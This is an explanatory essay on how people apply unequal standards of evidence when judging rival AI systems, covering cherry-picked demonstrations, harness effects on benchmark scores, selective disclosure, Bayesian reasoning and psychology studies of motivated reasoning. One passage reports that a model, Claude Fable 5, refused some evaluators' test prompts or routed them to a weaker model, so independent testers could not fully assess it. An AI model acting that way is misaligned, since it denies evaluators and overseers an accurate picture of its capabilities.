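# Asymmetric standards of evidence when judging rival AI systems

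## What it means to judge rival systems by different standards of evidence

People who compare two AI systems sometimes apply an asymmetric standard of evidence, which means they ask for more, better or different evidence about one than about the other to answer the same question. They may be developers with a product to sell, buyers, journalists, researchers or officials, and they typically go easier on their own system or one they already favour.

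In an invented example, firms A and B both sell software agents that book business travel. Firm A publishes three videos of its agent booking a complicated trip without a mistake, alongside a figure showing that firm B's agent fails on 25% of bookings. A's agent could be exactly as bad, even though a reader would conclude that it is reliable and B's is not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three tasks right in a row about 42% of the time. An agent that fails only 5% of the time would do so about 86% of the time. Three successes are therefore only about twice as likely from the better agent, which makes them weak evidence, and even that holds only if A filmed just three attempts. If A filmed ten and kept the best three, an agent that fails 25% of the time would almost always produce three videos without a mistake.

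A month later, firm A changes its approach. It now advertises that its agent completes 94% of bookings, averaged over a year, and reminds everyone of the day B's agent bought four hundred non-refundable tickets to the wrong city. Before, A told a story about its own agent and cited a statistic about B's; now it cites a statistic about its own and tells a story about B's. A's standard therefore can't be described as a preference for either demonstrations or averages, and the two advertisements are alike only in favoring A.

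### Some vocabulary

The four hundred tickets and each of A's videos are *anecdotes*, single cases or demonstrations that someone reports without giving the number of attempts. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs per unit of use across a defined group of cases, such as 25 failures per 100 bookings among all of B's customers last year. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures are counted, in this case the number of bookings. Ten botched trips are a serious problem if an agent has made fifty bookings but negligible if it has made a million.

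*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a *benchmark* as standardised datasets, tasks and metrics that make evaluations comparable across models and over time. One example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A *leaderboard* ranks systems by their benchmark results or by users' votes. For example, a website might rank forty AI booking agents by how many of the same 500 trips each gets right.

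Testing a model requires a *harness*, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits that stand between the model and the task. If A's agent can open the traveller's calendar during the test and B's cannot, the two have different harnesses. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome, from the agent harness, which lets the model use tools and act. Changing either harness can change the model's score.

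It also matters who does the testing. In a *vendor-run evaluation*, a developer tests its own system or a rival's and reports the result, as firm A did with its 94%. In a *third-party evaluation*, the tester develops none of the systems being compared. For example, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's answer to Fable, begins rolling out* set the company's claims beside results from the test suite of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. The boundary is not sharp, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from in-house testers through contracted ones to independent ones. Reuel and colleagues label a developer's results on other companies' models as third-party. That label seems wrong for comparisons between rivals, since a developer that tests a competitor has as much of a stake in the result as one that tests itself.

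### Where a standard can be unequal

A judge can apply different standards to two systems by accepting different kinds of evidence for each, checking the evidence for one more closely, or stopping the search for more evidence sooner for one than for the other. Standards can also differ when testers run the systems under different conditions or when the two sides disclose different information.

The travel advertisements use different kinds of evidence, stories for one firm and rates for the other. People can also apply different standards to a single benchmark score. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that policymakers ask what exactly a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. In their GPQA example, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and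 chemistry, and largely fails to support the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning. People may disagree with how strict this reading is, but a judge could apply it to every model. The standard becomes asymmetric when someone takes a favourite model's score as proof of reasoning but dismisses the same score from a competitor as mere skill at multiple choice.

Differences in how closely results are checked are harder to see, because each individual check may be proper. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then looked into the failures and found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random elements that made exact reproduction impossible. After the repairs, and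 with a less constrained agent harness, the model scored 95%. These checks were proper, but if a developer investigated only its own model's low scores and copied its rivals' scores unexamined, the comparison could be off by as much as fifty points even though every score was real.

People can apply different standards of evidence by continuing to look until they get a result they like, then stopping. A well-known illustration from outside AI is Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), in which a "Science Czar" rules on studies of the minimum wage. Economists bring him a statistically significant result in favour of the minimum wage. He asks for a stricter significance threshold and then a randomised trial, and they provide both, running the trial in every country in the world. He then worries that unpublished studies might have found the opposite.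 Each of these concerns is reasonable, but when another team reports a non-significant trend against the minimum wage in six restaurants in Ohio, he declares the debate over. An AI tester applies a similar double standard by reworking the prompts for their own model until they like its score, but accepting the first score they get for a rival model.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that study AI evaluation, published a remedy for the prompt-tuning version in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises testers to tune their prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark, report results only from a separate part, and record the settings they tried and discarded.

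Test conditions can matter more than the difference between two models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra twice. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Whether that is fair depends on what the score is compared with, and at launch there was little to compare. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* noted that Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5, had no published result on the benchmark yet. A later comparison of Astra in OpenAI's harness with a rival in ARC Prize's would favour Astra by up to 37 points because of the harness alone.

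The number of attempts also affects the score. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time, given three independent tries, gets at least one right about 98% of the time and all three right about 42% of the time. The first figure is useful to a programmer who needs only one good draft, and the second to an airline whose customers need every booking to work. A table that lists one system's 98% next to another's 42% doesn't show which system is better, because the same agent can produce both figures.

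Evaluators can hold models to the same standard without giving them identical prompts. NAAIMES holds that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for all models, but that prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators can still apply one rule in that case, by giving each model its best prompt and spending the same effort looking for it. Identical conditions also do not guarantee a fair result. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, discovered that some of its tasks asked agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. As Anthropic points out, this penalised models that followed the instructions and rewarded models that ignored them, even though they all took the same test.

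The remaining issue is disclosure. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan examined OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, now an old model. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It had used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The caption disclosed this but obscured that all the rival models in the chart had answered without it. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

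Only the developer can supply some of the information a comparison needs. Reuel and colleagues give the origin of training data, costs and infrastructure as examples. Developers also control the access that outside evaluators need, deciding who gets to use a model and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a recent case in which several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a less capable model. Disclosure can also make the more open firm look worse. If B publishes a log of every failure and A publishes none, a critic can quote B's failures but will find nothing to quote about A.

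### The symmetric standard and the swap test

The alternative is a symmetric standard, which sets one rule for what counts as evidence, how closely to check it and when to stop looking, regardless of whose system is being judged. The same rule covers test conditions and disclosure, since they determine what evidence exists. The idea is familiar in science, and MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, traces it to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose norm of universalism requires scientists to judge findings by impersonal criteria, whoever produced them. Under a symmetric standard, a judge can still look harder at one system for good reasons, as long as those reasons don't reduce to whose system it is.

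One can check for a double standard by swapping the names of the two systems, keeping the evidence the same, and asking whether the verdict would change.

If the three flawless videos were firm B's and the 25% failure rate were firm A's, A would surely not tell customers that B's agent is more reliable. It would ask how many attempts B had filmed, who had picked the trips, and whether the 25% came from ordinary bookings or unusually hard ones. These are good questions, but A didn't ask them when the videos were its own. The second advertisement has the same problem. If the bad day had been A's, A would rightly object that one bad day among many thousands of bookings proves very little, and the same is true of B's bad day.

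The swap test closely resembles an earlier method in psychology. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed that people who deliberately consider the opposite possibility should show less bias. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) quotes an instruction from that line of research, which told participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study just as highly, or as poorly, if it had produced the opposite result. The swap test instead keeps the result the same and changes the company it belongs to. MacCoun sets out several ways to demonstrate bias. In those terms, the swap test shows that a judge gives weight to a cue that deserves none, in this case a company's name.

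A standard can pass the swap test and still be bad. A buyer who believes any three videos from anybody will pass and still end up with bad software. A more troublesome case is a rule that names no firm but was chosen with one in mind. "Count only failures that reached the national press" applies to everyone but favors a firm that journalists ignore. Swapping the labels will not expose such a rule. It helps to ask whether the judge settled on the rule before seeing the results, which preregistration is meant to establish. NAAIMES describes preregistration as writing down, reviewing and approving the planned experiments before the tester sets up the model.

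### Motive, marketing and unequal knowledge

If firm A fails the swap test, at least three different things might have happened inside the company. They look much the same from outside, so the failure alone doesn't show that A is dishonest.

A's staff may sincerely believe their own advertisement. This would be motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion biases the reasoning that leads to it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they can. Without their noticing, the desire biases which memories and rules of inference they use to build that case. An engineer at A who has watched the agent succeed all year may recall the successes easily, think of a technical reason why B's design is bound to fail, and feel objective.

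A's marketing department may instead have applied different standards deliberately. MacCoun calls this advocacy, the selective use and emphasis of evidence without outright concealment or fabrication, and distinguishes it from fraud. He considers advocacy defensible where everyone understands that the setting is adversarial, as in a courtroom, and problematic where they don't. AI announcements fall somewhere in between. Most adults recognize an advertisement, but a table of benchmark scores looks more like science, and readers may well take it as such.

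The third possibility is that A knows more about its own agent than about B's. It has its own agent's logs and knows which failures were bugs it has since fixed, but it has only a news story and an old failure rate for B's. Something like this seems to have happened when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic compared the model with GPT-4 using scores OpenAI had published in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released newer GPT-4 Turbo versions. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. But he did not think the choice was unreasonable. Anthropic had added a footnote about higher GPT-4 scores from researchers at Microsoft, and OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, so even researchers at other labs had trouble picking the right version to compare against.

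Outsiders can usually establish that a developer treated rival systems unequally, at least where it has disclosed how it ran the tests, but they usually can't establish its motive. For example, it is documented that GPT-4o answered with chain-of-thought and its rivals without it, and the size of the effect is also known. Chan thinks OpenAI likely chose the higher figure because it made the improvement look larger. He may well be right, but he is guessing at the motive. Psychologists have had the same difficulty under far better conditions. In the 1970s, as Kunda recounts, critics showed that they could explain all of the supposed laboratory evidence for motivated reasoning without any motive, since people might reach self-serving conclusions merely because those fitted what they already believed.

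People who accuse others of bias may also be overconfident. MacCoun reviews evidence that partisans regard their own view as objective and so attribute their opponents' disagreement to bias. He admits that he made this mistake himself when he was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

Leaked emails or a company's later actions sometimes reveal its motives. If someone sends firm A the current failure rate for firm B's agent and A keeps publishing the old one, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation, but wishful thinking and salesmanship still are.

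## When unequal scrutiny is justified

The most common good reason to check one company's claim harder than another's is that the claim is surprising. If firm A says its booking agent now handles refunds, a buyer can mostly accept that. If A says the agent has handled a million bookings without a mistake, the buyer should ask for the logs, and should ask just as firmly if firm B made the claim.

### Surprising claims and unreliable tests

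Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why surprise matters. It is simplest when stated in odds, where 3 to 1 means 75%. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a buyer thinks that 80% of product tests are sound and always give the right answer. The other 20% are faulty, perhaps because of a buggy grader, and give a favourable result half the time whether or not the claim being tested is true. A favourable result then has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the buyer gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand, the result raises that to 90%, and the buyer still thinks the test is 80% likely to be sound. If the buyer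 gave the claim only a 2% chance, the same result raises that to about 16%, and the probability that the test was sound falls to 14%. Favourable results for very unlikely claims come mostly from faulty tests, so an hour of looking for a fault is much more likely to find one in the second case. This gives the buyer a reason to check that test more closely, even without a grudge against the vendor.

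In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found that advanced science graduate students rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with what they already believed. Practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over psychic phenomena did the same. Koehler concluded that the pattern could be defended on Bayesian grounds, though he also gave arguments against conducting science on Bayesian principles.

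This defence justifies discounting a surprising result only once. The buyer who ends at 16% has already taken into account that the test is probably broken. The buyer would count the surprise twice by then giving the test little weight because it has only a 14% chance of being sound, and recalculating from the original 2%. The result would be below 3%, almost as if the test had never been run.

The likelihood ratio was also 9 in both cases. Two claims, or two firms with different track records, can start from different odds, but the same result from the same test has to multiply those odds by the same number, whoever built the system. The ratio can differ if the testing differs. If A trained its model on the benchmark's questions, even a weak model would probably score well, so a high score would be weaker evidence, and the same would be true for B.

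### Looking harder at unwelcome results

People look harder at whatever they disagree with. Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs. Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that this can be reasonable. He imagines Cebes, who is sure that humans have no immortal soul, listening to Socrates argue that they do. In the unreasonable version, Cebes decides that the argument must have a flaw somewhere because its conclusion is false, and stops there. In the reasonable version, he suspects a flaw for the same reason, but goes through the argument line by line and finds an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. His prior belief led him to look, but he now rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason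 for someone who believed in immortal souls.

An Anthropic researcher investigated Claude's 42% score on CORE-Bench. Presumably nobody would have read the failures so closely if the score had been 90%, but the grader was still broken and had wrongly rejected the answer "96.12".

Kelly treats how long to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question, which can depend on whether one has a plane to catch. He points out that scientists put far more work into anomalies than into results their theories already explain, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper went further and allowed people with a well-founded belief to give a result less weight because it disagrees with that belief. Kelly objects that the conclusion would then depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Suppose two equally good tests, one favouring A's agent and one favouring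 B's, each have a likelihood ratio of 3, so that they should cancel out. An undecided buyer reads A's first and comes to favour A, and therefore lets B's test move the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The buyer ends up 67% confident in A, but would have ended up 67% confident in B after reading the same reports in the opposite order.

Checking some evidence harder than the rest skews the evidence a person ends up with, even when every flaw found is real. Kelly thinks someone who doesn't know this is happening can still be reasonable, but that anyone who does know should become less confident in the beliefs that benefited. If an AI developer's engineers check a hundred of their own model's failures and find that thirty were grading errors, they have a decent reason to think that a rival's unchecked failures on the same test include many grading errors too. They can check a sample of those failures,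 or at least stop quoting the rival's raw score beside their own corrected one.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) argues that selective scrutiny can be rational even for people who know they are doing it. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader who looks for the flaw will find it half the time if it is there. On the usual Bayesian account, a reader who finds nothing should lower the probability of a flaw to one third. Averaged over both outcomes, the probability after the search is still 50%, so readers can't predict that searching will push their opinion in a particular direction. Dorst replies that real readers who find no flaw, unlike those who find one, don't know exactly how much the result should change their opinion, since they may have missed something. In his model, a reader who finds nothing puts the probability of a flaw at one third if the study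 is sound, but at two thirds if it has a flaw the reader half-noticed. The average is then 58%. For a reader who began 25% confident in the study's conclusion, the expected confidence after the search is 24.2%.

A long series of studies can make a difference even when each one makes almost no difference by itself. Dorst proves, in a model built on word puzzles and coin tosses, that a person can expect each step to improve their accuracy and still be almost certain that the whole series will make them nearly sure of a claim they now consider 50% likely. The proof assumes that the person forgets each puzzle's details and keeps only the resulting opinion.

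Dorst's argument is more convincing for a person reading the news than for an organisation that tests AI systems. He accepts that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate by scrutinising both sides evenly, and a testing organisation is choosing a policy. It can also keep logs, so it needn't forget why it reached a verdict. It can measure how strongly a failed search for faults counts as evidence by planting known faults in a set of results and counting how many its checkers catch. That count removes most of the ambiguity, and Kelly's correction then applies. Neither philosopher's argument explains all the ways people treat evidence unequally. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) found that people also treat anecdotes as evidence when they like the conclusion, which extra care with unwelcome results can't explain.

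### One good result out of five

The skew can also come from whoever supplies the evidence. In another of Kelly's examples, a person hears about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on everything bad and withholds everything good. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable until the person learns about this filtering, but not afterwards. Buyers who depend on vendors' announcements have a similar problem, except that they usually hear the good news and not the bad.

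Suppose a test favours a new system with probability 0.9 if the system is better than the old one, and with probability 0.3 if it isn't. One favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a buyer's belief that the new system is better from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the vendor ran five independent tests like this and shows only one that came out well. A better system would almost certainly produce at least one favourable result in five, but a system that isn't better would also do so 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 and the buyer's belief to about 55%.

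That figure averages over very different possibilities, as the full set of results would show:

| Favourable results out of five | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 11.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.1% |

A vendor with four good results and one bad one would do much better to publish all five than only its favourite, provided buyers believed there were no others.

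The discount comes from how the vendor picked the result, and the number of tests matters only because it gives the vendor more results to pick from. A result would keep its full ratio of 3 if the vendor had named that test as its official one before running any of the five, or if the five tests were so alike that they always agreed. Buyers rarely know these details. A buyer who thinks the vendor is equally likely to have run one test or five, and would have kept quiet about a bad result, should use a ratio of about 1.7, which gives a probability of 63%. Developers gain the same advantage when they submit many variants of a model to a leaderboard and keep the best score.

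Selective reporting also weakens bad news about competitors. A single unfavourable result should lower a buyer's confidence in a system from 50% to 12.5%. If a rival ran five tests and published one that the system failed, the buyer's confidence should fall only to about 29%.

These calculations don't depend on which firm produced the result. If A published the best of five results and B published the only test it ran, even A's staff should give B's result more weight than their own. It also matters which kinds of results tend to go unpublished. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result against the researchers' own theory should carry the same weight as one in its favour. Where researchers or vendors tend to withhold disappointing results, an unfavourable result should carry more weight because it was published despite that tendency.

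### What a flawless demonstration is worth

Milgrom gives "a period without failure" as an example of good news about a system. How good the news is depends on the number of trials. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of tasks and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n for reasonably large *n*.

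A hundred flawless bookings therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, and about three hundred rule out rates above 1%. The shortcut is too crude for very small numbers, and for three bookings the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%. A's three videos are therefore compatible at this standard with an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, even if A filmed nothing else.

A record with some failures can be better evidence of reliability than a spotless one. If A's agent has made 20 bookings without an error, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. If B's has made 1,000 with two errors, the bound is about 0.6%. A could truthfully advertise that its agent has never failed and B's has failed twice, without mentioning how many bookings each has made.

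The rule works only if the trials resemble the work the agent will do and someone counted all of them. Results from three hundred simple return flights are weak evidence about trips with four connections. If A deleted the failed takes, *n* is unknown and the formula can't be used.

### What silence is worth

A vendor may publish nothing about a quality that matters to buyers. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may reveal or conceal each of them, but cannot lie. Milgrom showed that if buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something, they will assume the worst about it, so he might as well reveal everything.

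Suppose ten firms have agents that score 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% on a test that everyone knows they have taken. If buyers assumed that a silent firm was average, at 55%, every firm scoring 60% or more would publish. The average of the remaining firms would then be 30%, so the firms with 40% and 50% would publish too. This continues until only the firm with 10% has any reason to stay silent, so buyers can infer its score.

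Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that any fact left out is no more favorable than the weakest one shown. Readers can sensibly treat a short table of benchmark scores the same way if they know which other benchmarks the developer ran.

Buyers usually don't know whether a silent firm has a result to report. Milgrom's main result requires them to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose each of the ten firms had only a 50% chance of having taken the test. A silent firm might be hiding a bad score or might have none. By the same reasoning as before, firms that know they scored 40% or less stay silent, the others that took the test publish, and buyers should estimate a silent firm's score at about 46%. The firm that scored 10% now loses almost nothing by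 staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never ran the test.

A missing score is stronger evidence of a poor result when the developer is likely to have run the benchmark. A developer that drops a benchmark it reported for its last four models probably has a score and doesn't like it. Claude Fable 5 had no ARC-AGI-3 result when GPT-6 Astra launched, but this is much weaker evidence, because the benchmark was new and nobody may have run the model on it yet.

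Readers also tend to be more trusting than Milgrom's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had people play a disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone who assumes that every result missing from a rival's table is bad, but overlooks the gaps in a favourite's, is making Milgrom's inference about the rival and these receivers' mistake about the favourite.

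### Isolated demands for rigor

In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander calls strictness that appears only when it is convenient an *isolated demand for rigor*. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he took isn't the one they owned. Yet when he puts the proceeds in a bank, he expects to get his own money back. Alexander doesn't object to the philosophy if Heraclitus lives by it, or to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the statistics behind IQ, since by Alexander's account Shalizi is that strict about everything. Alexander's test is whether the person making a demand would apply it equally to everything else.

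As stated, the test is a little too strong, because some claims and uses call for more evidence than others. A claim that booking software has a refund button needs less evidence than a claim that it has made a million bookings without error, and a hospital should ask more of software that doses patients than of software that books its staff's flights. A better question is whether the reason for the demand also applies to the system that is spared it. Suppose a critic refuses to accept B's benchmark scores until an outside laboratory repeats the tests, because developers have an interest in good scores, but then quotes the scores that A's developer reported. A's developer has the same interest, so the demand is isolated. If an outside laboratory has already repeated A's tests, the demand is fair, because the critic is asking B's developer only for what A's developer has already provided.

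A vendor's interest in the outcome is a good reason to suspect that it reported its results selectively, as the five-test example shows, and to ask how many tests it ran. When two vendors compete, both have such an interest, so the question is justified for both. If vendor A's engineers know they ran only one test, they can privately give its result full weight while discounting vendor B's. But they can't expect the public to do the same until they show that they ran only one.

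Demands based on a low prior are harder to assess, because the person making them can always say that the claim is still too surprising. In *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi*, Williams complains that sceptics have almost universally insisted on different standards for research into psychic phenomena, which leaves considerable ambiguity about what standard the evidence has to meet. He discusses proposals for a Bayesian framework that would make such assumptions explicit. In the earlier example, a buyer who gave a claim a 2% chance could say in advance that three independent favourable tests, each with a ratio of 9, would be enough, since they would raise that chance to about 94%. The Science Czar names a significance threshold but never says what evidence would settle the question.

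An isolated demand for rigor may still point to a real fault. B's benchmark may well be broken even if A noticed only because it was losing. The remedy is to fix the benchmark and then apply the same objection to A's results.

Another sign is how the person making the demand reacts to the offer of a better test. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that, roughly speaking, when two people start from different priors, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. If A's managers really believe their agent is better, they should expect a well-run comparison to win over some of B's customers. They might still refuse one because of the cost or to protect trade secrets, but a firm that keeps demanding better evidence about its rival and keeps turning down chances to produce it probably doesn't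 expect the results to favor its own agent.

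## Experiments on how people weigh evidence about themselves and others

Some psychologists study unequal standards of evidence by giving people welcome or unwelcome news and watching how they check it. Others ask people to predict their own behaviour and then other people's. The experiments described here were about medical tests, political arguments, voting and charity, so they can only suggest how people would judge rival AI systems. A direct test would ask people to rate the same chatbot answer under different companies' names.

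### Good news needs less checking

In three experiments published in 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez found that people needed less information to reach a conclusion they liked than one they didn't. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one set-up, a sham test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. People with good news were satisfied sooner. According to Edwards and Smith, people with bad news were also more likely to challenge the test's accuracy. Some of that doubt may have been sensible, since most people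 don't have dangerous deficiencies.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) found something similar with political beliefs. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to the criticisms. Both camps found the study on their own side more convincing, and they ended up further apart than they started. Edwards and Smith pointed out that the experiment covered only one issue and supplied the criticisms, so participants may have objected to things they would never have questioned on their own.

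Edwards and Smith asked 54 students at the University of Michigan to rate 14 one-line arguments, one on each side of seven issues such as abortion and the death penalty. The students had given their own opinions on the issues four to six weeks earlier. Edwards and Smith told them to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, the students spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with and rated them about half as strong as arguments they agreed with. When they later listed their thoughts on these five issues, those who disagreed with a conclusion wrote many more rebuttals than those who agreed with it.

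People might find more flaws in the other side's arguments because they know more about their own side. To check this, Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment with 85 students at Brown University, chosen because they had similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. All of them read the same argument against the death penalty. Those who disagreed listed 5.2 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Students who disagreed and had strong feelings wrote the most rebuttals, but they also restated the same points more often. A developer's long list of objections to a rival's benchmark result may likewise include the same objection more than once.

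The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes the double standard as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, and almost any evidence has some flaw, so people can usually answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this idea with a logic puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). In the original puzzle, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people pick the 4, which can't break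 it, and overlook the 7. Usually only about 20% solve the puzzle.

Dawson and colleagues used a version of the Wason selection task with a rule that some people would want to be false. They gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how emotional they were, then a rule that everyone with either high or low emotionality dies early. To test the rule, the students chose two of four cards describing monks and rabbis. Among students whose own group was supposed to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Picking two cards at random would succeed 17% of the time.

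The second experiment had 80 students, who could turn over as many cards as they liked. The rules were stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers." Students who tested a negative stereotype about their own group chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 16% for everyone else. Students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group chose correctly only 14% of the time, so familiarity with the group doesn't explain the difference.

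These students reasoned better when they disliked the conclusion, because they looked for the case that could prove it wrong. Firm A's engineers may likewise be unusually good at finding faults in firm B's booking agent and unusually bad at finding them in their own. Dawson and colleagues add that people who dislike a claim usually accept it if the evidence is solid. The double standard therefore probably matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it often is when two AI systems have similar scores.

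### Predicting oneself and predicting others

In these experiments, people judged the same kind of evidence differently depending on whether they liked the conclusion. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, studied a situation more like that of the two travel firms, whose advertisements switch between statistics and individual cases. They asked why people think they are more likely than their peers to behave well. People might be too generous about themselves or too cynical about everyone else, and comparing both predictions with what people do can show which.

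Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives results from three of the pair's experiments with students:

| Behaviour | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

All of these predictions were too high, but people overestimated themselves by 23 to 40 percentage points and their peers by only 3 to 13.

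Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference to base rates, the rates of a behavior in the population, which people used to predict what others would do but were unwilling to use for themselves. Suppose a student hears that 43% of her classmates bought a daffodil last year. She would sensibly guess that a classmate she doesn't know has about a 43% chance of buying one this year. She should start from the same figure for herself and adjust it only if she has good evidence that she is unusual. Instead she thinks about how much she cares about cancer research and concludes that she will almost certainly buy one.

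Even if people are too optimistic about themselves on the whole, their self-knowledge might still help distinguish those who will vote from those who won't. To test this, the researchers gave peers five pieces of information about another student's view of an upcoming election. The peers' predictions correlated with actual voting at 0.48 and the students' own predictions at 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the students' extra knowledge about themselves made almost no difference to how well they predicted.

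Dunning thinks people exempt themselves from pressures that they know affect everyone else. In another experiment, he and Emily Balcetis described a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces to students, who said they were about 90% likely to help pick them up, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% to help in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% helped in a group. The students were too optimistic about others as well, but they predicted the effect of the group on others quite accurately and assumed that it wouldn't affect them.

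People also predict their own exam results largely from the score they are aiming for, while they predict other people's results from past scores, which is more accurate. A developer makes the same mistake if it forecasts its next model's reliability from its engineers' plans but a competitor's from the failure rate of that competitor's last model. It could correct this by checking how often its own earlier plans worked out.

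Culture affects how large these errors are. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies in which people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would behave, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. Dunning describes one of the studies, in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave about as many as predicted.

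The students were also judging peers rather than rivals, and had no reason to want their classmates to stay at home on election day. If firm A's managers resemble these students, they will overrate their own agent but judge B's agent about right. If they resemble the students who read arguments they disliked, they will also judge B's too harshly. A firm that makes only the first mistake needs to lower its opinion of its own agent, while a firm that makes both also needs to raise its opinion of B's.

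### Motive or more information

People know much more about themselves than about others, and this alone can lead them to judge themselves differently in ways that look self-serving. Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at difficult ones. A person who simply wanted to feel superior would presumably think they were better at both.

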